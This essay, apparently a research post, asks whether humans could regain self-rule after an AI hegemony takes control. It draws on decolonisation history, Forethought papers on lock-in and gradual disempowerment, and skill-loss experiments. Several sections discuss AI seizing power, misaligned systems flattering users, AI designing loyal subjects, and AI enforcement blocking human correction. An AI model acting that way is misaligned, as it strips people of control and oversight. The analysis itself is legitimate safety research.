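Humans might agree with one another after long reflection because they begin with similar instincts, while an AI system with a different starting point might reach different conclusions. If so, an AI-backed human regime would be more likely than a misaligned AI to reach conclusions that its subjects could accept.

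On the other hand, the essay's standard is demanding: people must agree closely enough to achieve most of the value the future could hold, which might require agreement on exactly which experiences are best. Freeing a subject people would require much less agreement. Utilitarians, libertarians and many religious believers could all conclude, for different reasons, that humans should govern themselves on one planet, and still disagree about the rest of the universe. This makes a sympathetic conclusion more likely than the essay's pessimism might suggest.

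But some moral conclusions would be bad for the conquered. A hegemony convinced that only pleasure matters might decide that humans are an inefficient way to produce it. According to the essay, if there is a correct moral view, most people would probably find it very strange, so a hegemony that discovered it might not do what humans hoped.

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that their argument would be limited if all institutions that pursued philosophy seriously ended up behaving in much the same way. Only institutions that refused to investigate some questions could then preserve the full variety of values. They hope few would refuse. But a regime that halted philosophy to stop its goals from drifting could keep values that would not survive careful thought.

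The regime's other precautions against drift would also hinder moral change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest building simpler AI systems to recognise troublesome arguments and keep them from the other systems, and the regime could reset any system that an argument had convinced. A correct and persuasive argument for freeing humans might therefore have no effect, because the regime would treat any system the argument persuaded as faulty.

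### A dictator with nobody to answer to

A human dictator backed by AI might not take such precautions, and could have a change of heart. This has happened on a small scale. King Jigme Singye Wangchuck of Bhutan pressed his country to adopt parliamentary democracy although many of his subjects were reluctant, and gave up the throne in 2006.

MacAskill accepts that a global dictator might later cede power or reflect at length on his values. But moral progress has often depended on open debate, which pressures people to justify their views. A dictator would face no such pressure and would never have to hear an opposing argument. MacAskill also thinks that anyone likely to become a global dictator is more likely than most people to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. If technology let such a ruler live indefinitely, self-interest alone would give him a reason never to give up power.

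AI advisers might not do much to persuade a dictator to let conquered people go. The Forethought essay compares them to the advisers politicians choose today, who usually share the politician's outlook and work out how to put it into practice. A dictator could ask his AI advisers how to keep his empire without ever asking them whether he should keep it.

But if a dictator decided to let people go, loyal AI would make it easier. Macmillan's officials could delay him, and in April 1961 French generals in Algiers attempted a coup to stop de Gaulle from leaving. AI officials and soldiers that obeyed the ruler would not delay him or attempt a coup. However, if the regime's founder had told its AI systems to enforce a permanent constitution, they might block the change even if he had come to want it himself.

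### When nobody outside is watching

Foreign pressure worked on the Dutch because they needed American money. The growing number of critics also helped. *Decolonization* (Jansen and Osterhammel, 2017) presents the end of colonial empires partly as a project opposed to imperialism in the name of moral justice. Each newly independent colony could join the United Nations and vote against the remaining empires. In December 1960 the General Assembly called for a speedy end to colonialism by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions.

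Under a global AI hegemony there would be no independent country to vote, lend money or impose sanctions. The hegemony would also face no outside pressure to conform, which has often changed values as well as policy. For much of the nineteenth century, the Mormon Church defended men's right to have several wives. Under intense pressure from the American government, the church's president announced a revelation against new plural marriages in 1890. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. The Forethought essay uses this case to show that agreement sometimes comes from pressure to conform, so past moral progress does not guarantee progress where nobody can apply pressure.

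It also points out that many groups ended wrongs against themselves by protesting, striking and persuading others. Farmed chickens can do none of this, and humans kill some 200 million of them a day. People under an AI hegemony would be somewhere in between, because they could explain what they wanted, but a strike would not hurt a ruler that did not need their work.

An AI-backed regime that ruled only part of the world would still have neighbours whose opinion might matter. A global hegemony would have none, and the nearest substitute is speculative. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that agents who reason alike in distant parts of a vast universe have grounds to respect one another's values even though they can never communicate. A system that accepted this might treat humans well for the sake of distant agents who cared about them.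 It would first have to accept a disputed theory of rational choice, then decide that there were enough such agents to matter.

### An AI that cares a little

A misaligned AI might still care about humans to some degree, perhaps because its makers partly succeeded in aligning it. A little concern might be enough, since human freedom would take so few resources. If limited autonomy takes 0.11% of the hegemony's resources, a system willing to give up as much as 0.2% for human self-rule will grant it, even if it otherwise cares only about building computers.

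The Forethought essay makes a related argument about wealthy humans. People's selfish wants tend to become less urgent as they grow richer, so even someone with a weak wish to do good should eventually spend most of a vast fortune on it. The essay doubts that this will happen, because some people want ever more galaxies or shrines for themselves. Today's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their wealth might be expected to earn. But 6% would be more than enough for a subject people, because humans would not need most of the hegemony's wealth.

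If several AI systems ruled together, humans could also benefit from the concern of just one. The essay gives the example of a multi-millionaire who loves Roman coins bearing Julius Caesar's portrait. He can acquire most of them with a small share of the world's money, because their owners would rather have the cash. Similarly, an AI partner with 1% of the resources might buy human freedom from partners who did not value control very highly. But those partners could also exploit its concern by threatening to harm humans unless it paid them.

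Concern for people's welfare would lead an AI to release them only if it included respect for their wish to govern themselves. An AI that wanted humans to be safe and comfortable might keep control of them, because free people start wars and take risks. It might even alter them so that they were happier under its rule. European empires often claimed to rule for their subjects' good, and the claim gave officials a reason to stay.

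### Autonomy without power

A hegemony would most likely prefer to grant freedoms that left its military position untouched. People could elect governments, make laws, keep their languages and bring up their children as they liked, but they could not build weapons of mass destruction, create a rival power or leave to settle space.

If an AI hegemony let people go, their freedom might be narrower than it sounds. A university with enough computers might be able to train a dangerous AI system, and a medical laboratory might be able to make a dangerous virus, so inspectors would need access to both. Human governments could debate taxes and schools freely while the hegemony decided what research anyone could do.

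It would still be a form of recovery, since people would again rule themselves in most of daily life. Poles in Austrian Galicia had less self-rule than this and valued it. But the hegemony could take it back. The United States ended its recognition of the Menominee tribe of Wisconsin in 1961, against the wishes of many members, and restored it in 1973 after they campaigned in Washington. The Menominee had allies and votes, and could appeal to courts that the government obeyed. An AI hegemony would obey courts or voters only if it chose to.

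The hegemony's own stability could make the arrangement last. Nicholas I took away Poland's constitution when he decided it no longer suited him. An AI hegemony that had human self-rule among its goals from the start, and kept those goals from changing, would not reverse itself in this way. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that some stability could be desirable for reasons like this, such as permanently protecting basic human rights. The hegemonies least likely to change their minds therefore include both the worst and the most dependable, and people's freedom would depend mainly on what the AI valued when it took power.

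## Could people make use of an opening if one came?

If an AI hegemony collapsed or let people go, they would then have to run things themselves. The Congo was badly prepared to run itself when Belgium left in June 1960. It had fewer than 30 university graduates, and its army had no Congolese officers. The soldiers mutinied within a week, and the richest province declared its own independence a few days later.

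Poland, Korea and the Baltic states were better equipped to use an opening. Each people had a common language and numbered about a million or more. Poland had officials from Galicia and officers from the wartime legions, and the Balts had elected parliaments. Poles and Koreans also had leaders abroad who could speak for them. The empires that ruled Poland had needed Polish soldiers, which gave the Poles bargaining power.

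Whether a people could use an opening depends largely on whether it has officials who can govern. *Statehood Without Capacity* (2026) argues that a country can be legally sovereign for a long time without gaining the ability to govern, and that it stays fragile in the meantime. Under an AI hegemony, machines might do all the governing, leaving no people with experience of it. If the hegemony were global, exiles would also have no foreign country to go to.

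### Survival and numbers

Human extinction would make recovery impossible. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there is a more than 50% chance that another species would build a civilisation before the Earth became uninhabitable. That might matter a great deal for the long-run future, but it would not be a recovery for humans, just as the German-speaking kingdom of Prussia was not a recovery for the Old Prussians.

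A people that survives in small numbers can grow again. If 10 million humans were left and their numbers grew by 1% a year, they would reach a billion in about 460 years. They would also have an advantage over the Latvians, who had to share their country with settlers who stayed after Soviet rule ended. An AI hegemony would not need human settlers, so if it fell completely, it would leave no rival population on the land.

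### When rulers stop needing people

For centuries, Japan's rulers relied on the samurai, a hereditary class of warriors. Conscripted peasants could do the same job with modern rifles. The government introduced conscription in 1873, and by 1876 it had ended the samurai's stipends and forbidden most of them to wear swords. When samurai in the south-west rebelled in 1877, the conscripts beat them.

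Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, mentions the samurai as a mild precedent for what could happen to most people if AI and robots did their work, but thinks the closest precedent is the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism. He argues that throughout history the owners of capital have depended on workers, and a country's military power has depended on its population. If AI and robots ended both kinds of dependence, elites would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education and none to pay displaced workers a basic income. He presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

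Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a similar process, "gradual disempowerment", which can happen without any AI system seizing power. A government today needs citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, so it has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content, even if nobody in charge cares about them. Citizens can also pressure the government by refusing to cooperate.

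If AI systems take over the work, the government can get its revenue from companies that run on AI and replace its clerks and soldiers with AI too. Consulting the public also slows a ministry down. If each office keeps choosing the cheaper and faster option, people can end up excluded without anyone deciding to exclude them.

People's losses in one area then make it harder for them to defend themselves in another. Without wages, they have less money to support parties and newspapers, and so less influence over the laws that might have protected their income. A culture that was bad for humans could also keep growing if machines produced the food and spread the ideas. In the past, a movement that persuaded its followers to stop working would soon run out of food and money.

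This could produce an AI hegemony without a war or a coup. It would also leave people poorly prepared for the hegemony's fall, because they would have lost their working institutions as it formed.

Critics doubt that everyone would lose power in this way. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, points out that people who own capital would still have an income after wages disappeared. If AI systems earned wages, states could tax those at more than 50%. The author also asks why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves, when truthful AI could warn them. The author guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. In the comments on *Gradual disempowerment*,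 the paper's page on the forum LessWrong, one reader also found the argument for concentrated power more robust.

But capital helps its owners only while someone enforces their property rights. Russia confiscated the estates of many Polish nobles who had supported the rising of 1863. Formal authority can also outlast real power, as it has for the British monarch, in whose name Parliament still makes laws. And the criticism changes little for most people, because a human regime backed by AI would not need anything from them either.

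The notes also describe a version that turned out more convincing than expected. It has about 20 leading AI companies, whose systems don't seek power but are somewhat misaligned. Customers come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the risks, and they treat warnings as attacks on their status. A growing share of the economy goes to activities of no value to humans. People might never look for an opening, because they would not know they had lost anything.

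According to the notes, a slow process would at least give people time to respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks they would use it. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in a similar account, include feedback that makes the process worse but none that slows it down. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for limits on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that the workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.

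He is right that people would resist, but they might not succeed. He accepts that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. The screenwriters could strike effectively because studios still needed scripts. Resistance would probably have to come early, while people still had work to withhold. Even a failed movement could be useful later if it left behind schools and businesses, like those of Poland's "organic work".

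### Would anyone still know how?

If AI systems did all the skilled work, most people would have little reason to learn it. Carvalho expects them to invest less in new skills and to have fewer skilled people to learn from. If people stopped training as engineers, the last to qualify, at 25, would be 85 after sixty years. None would be alive after about 120 years, which is how long the Poles waited.

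Recent experiments have tested how well people manage without AI after using it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 85 people had an AI assistant for part of a reading comprehension task, while 83 worked alone throughout. On the last three problems, when nobody had the assistant, the AI group solved 76% and the others solved 89%. The AI group also skipped more problems, which the researchers took as a sign that they had become less persistent. Earlier experiments with mathematical problems gave similar results.

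*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles in three phases, with AI help available only in the second. In the third, those who had asked for help got 3.42 items right per minute, about 11% fewer than the 3.86 for those who had not. This is weaker evidence, because people chose whether to ask, and those who did may have been worse at the puzzles to begin with. People's scores while using AI also overestimated how well they did afterwards on their own.

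A third experiment, reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), found no such harm. Researchers randomly gave some participants an AI assistant for a task that involved finding the root cause of a problem, then had everyone answer questions about the task without AI. Those who had used the assistant did no worse, and the less educated among them did modestly better. But the questions came immediately and were about the same task, so the researchers do not claim that anyone gained a lasting skill.

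These experiments support some concern that people may become less willing to struggle with a problem. But they provide little evidence about a society in which nobody has trained a doctor for fifty years, because all three tested people soon after they had used AI, and the participants were not losing a profession.

Fogbank, a secret material that the United States used in nuclear warheads, may be a better guide to long-term loss. The government stopped making it around 1990 and needed more in the 2000s. By then nearly all the staff who knew how to make it had left, and they had kept few records. The government spent years and tens of millions of dollars learning to make it again. So a rich country lost a difficult skill within about a generation, but recovered it in much less time.

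In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that some losses of expertise would be permanent. Once human institutions had fallen far enough behind, money would achieve more if spent on AI than on rebuilding them, so no rational institution would rebuild them. He supports this with a simulation, which mostly shows what follows from his own assumptions. The argument also applies only while the AI is running. After a collapse, AI would no longer be available as a cheaper alternative to training engineers.

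### Living on the ruler's machines

Losing a skill doesn't always make people less powerful. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. These people lose nothing important as long as the satellites work. But if an AI hegemony ran the satellites and they failed when it collapsed, these people would be unable to navigate.

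Something like this happened in Britain after Roman rule ended around AD 410. Much of the economy had depended on supplying and paying the Roman army. Within a few decades, people had largely stopped using coins, the big potteries had closed and most towns had emptied. The Britons governed themselves again in small kingdoms, but they were much poorer, and Anglo-Saxon rulers later took over most of what is now England.

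People today depend far more on distant machines than the Britons did. About half of the world's population eats food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser. If an AI hegemony ran the gas wells, fertiliser plants and ships, and they all stopped at once, food might run out before anyone learned to restart them, and most people could die in the same year they regained their freedom.

People who knew they depended on the hegemony to survive might not want it to fall. During a crisis, human technicians might work to keep it running even if they opposed its rule. A hegemony that looked after people well could make this problem worse, because they would have less reason to maintain their own farms, power plants and clinics.

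Some people would depend on AI less than others. Jedlička expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds because their laws and institutions differ. Some communities also deliberately limit their use of technology. The roughly 400,000 Amish in North America still buy things from the wider economy, but many farm with horses and do without the public electricity grid. A few such groups could preserve skills that everyone else had lost, if the hegemony left them alone.

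Limited autonomy would help most. If people ran their own farms, water supplies and courts under the hegemony, they could keep running them without it. Galicia's autonomy under Austrian rule helped Poland in this way. An AI hegemony might allow such autonomy, since running farms and courts doesn't make people a military threat.

### Would people still want to rule themselves?

Many Koreans resented Japan's attempt to turn them into Japanese. Psychologists call this response reactance, the tendency to resist when people feel that someone is taking away their freedom. Jedlička expects reactance to contribute to opposition to AI.

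A ruler that people liked would provoke less of it. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude to see how often it might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort a user's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Some users asked Claude for permission to make everyday decisions and addressed it as "Master". Others sent personal messages that Claude had written and later regretted sending them.

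Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Among conversations with user feedback, these also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not tell why. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm, and Anthropic was not trying to gain control over anyone. An AI hegemony seeking control could give every child a patient, entertaining tutor, and parents might be grateful for it.

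MacAskill goes much further and suggests that a ruler could design people who approve of the regime and so need no policing. He thinks a future dictatorship is much more likely to look like this than like *The Handmaid's Tale*, in which much of the population secretly hates the regime. He has human dictators in mind, but an AI hegemony could use the same methods. If it then fell, its former subjects might see its fall as a disaster, rather than as an opportunity like the one the Poles saw in 1918, and try to rebuild the regime.

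How long such loyalty would last depends on how the ruler produced it. Children born after the collapse would grow up without it if it came from schools and AI tutors, or if the ruler had to alter each embryo in a laboratory. But if the ruler had made a genetic change that parents passed on to their children, the loyalty could outlast the hegemony by thousands of years.

### Starting again

The simple formula *h*/(*h*+*e*) assumes that if a people loses its ability to recover, the loss is permanent. That is true of extinction, and perhaps of inherited loyalty. But population, skills and institutions can come back if enough people survive and have enough time.

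People might have much more time to use an opening than earlier conquered peoples did. Poles and Koreans had to act within weeks because foreign armies were close by. If a global AI hegemony collapsed completely, no other power would be waiting to replace it, and people could spend generations learning to govern themselves. They would have to hurry only if part of the hegemony survived or another AI system could take over.

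Written records can keep knowledge available for centuries. Hebrew died out as an everyday spoken language around AD 200, but Jews continued to pray, study and write in it. In the 1880s a few families in Palestine began raising their children in Hebrew, and millions of people speak it today. Old Prussian also survives in print, but no community went on using it.

Keeping many copies would protect the subjects' books just as it would protect a ruler's files. Suppose 1,000 libraries hold the same basic texts on farming, medicine and engineering, and each has an independent 1% chance of being destroyed every year. Even if nobody made another copy, the chance that at least one library would survive 500 years is about 99.9%. But a hegemony could deliberately destroy all the libraries, and then the losses would no longer be independent. It could alter digital records even more easily.

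Timothy B. Lee points out that much of the knowledge needed to run chip factories is in the heads of the people who look after the machines rather than in books. The same would be true of many other industries. But people could govern themselves long before they could make advanced chips. Most Poles lived in the countryside in 1918, and their state still raised an army and won a war.

Survivors might also inherit useful equipment. A solar panel that loses 0.5% of its output a year still produces about 86% as much after 30 years. Working robots, stocks of medicine and the results of AI research could save survivors decades of work if they had access to them. But much of the equipment might need spare parts that nobody could make, or work only for the system that built it.

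Some of what the hegemony left behind would be dangerous. In November 1918 Poles took rifles from German soldiers and used them to defend a new state, but a group that gained control of an abandoned robot army could use it to rule everyone else. The AI systems best able to teach people medicine and engineering might be copies of the one that had ruled them, and switching one on could bring the hegemony back.
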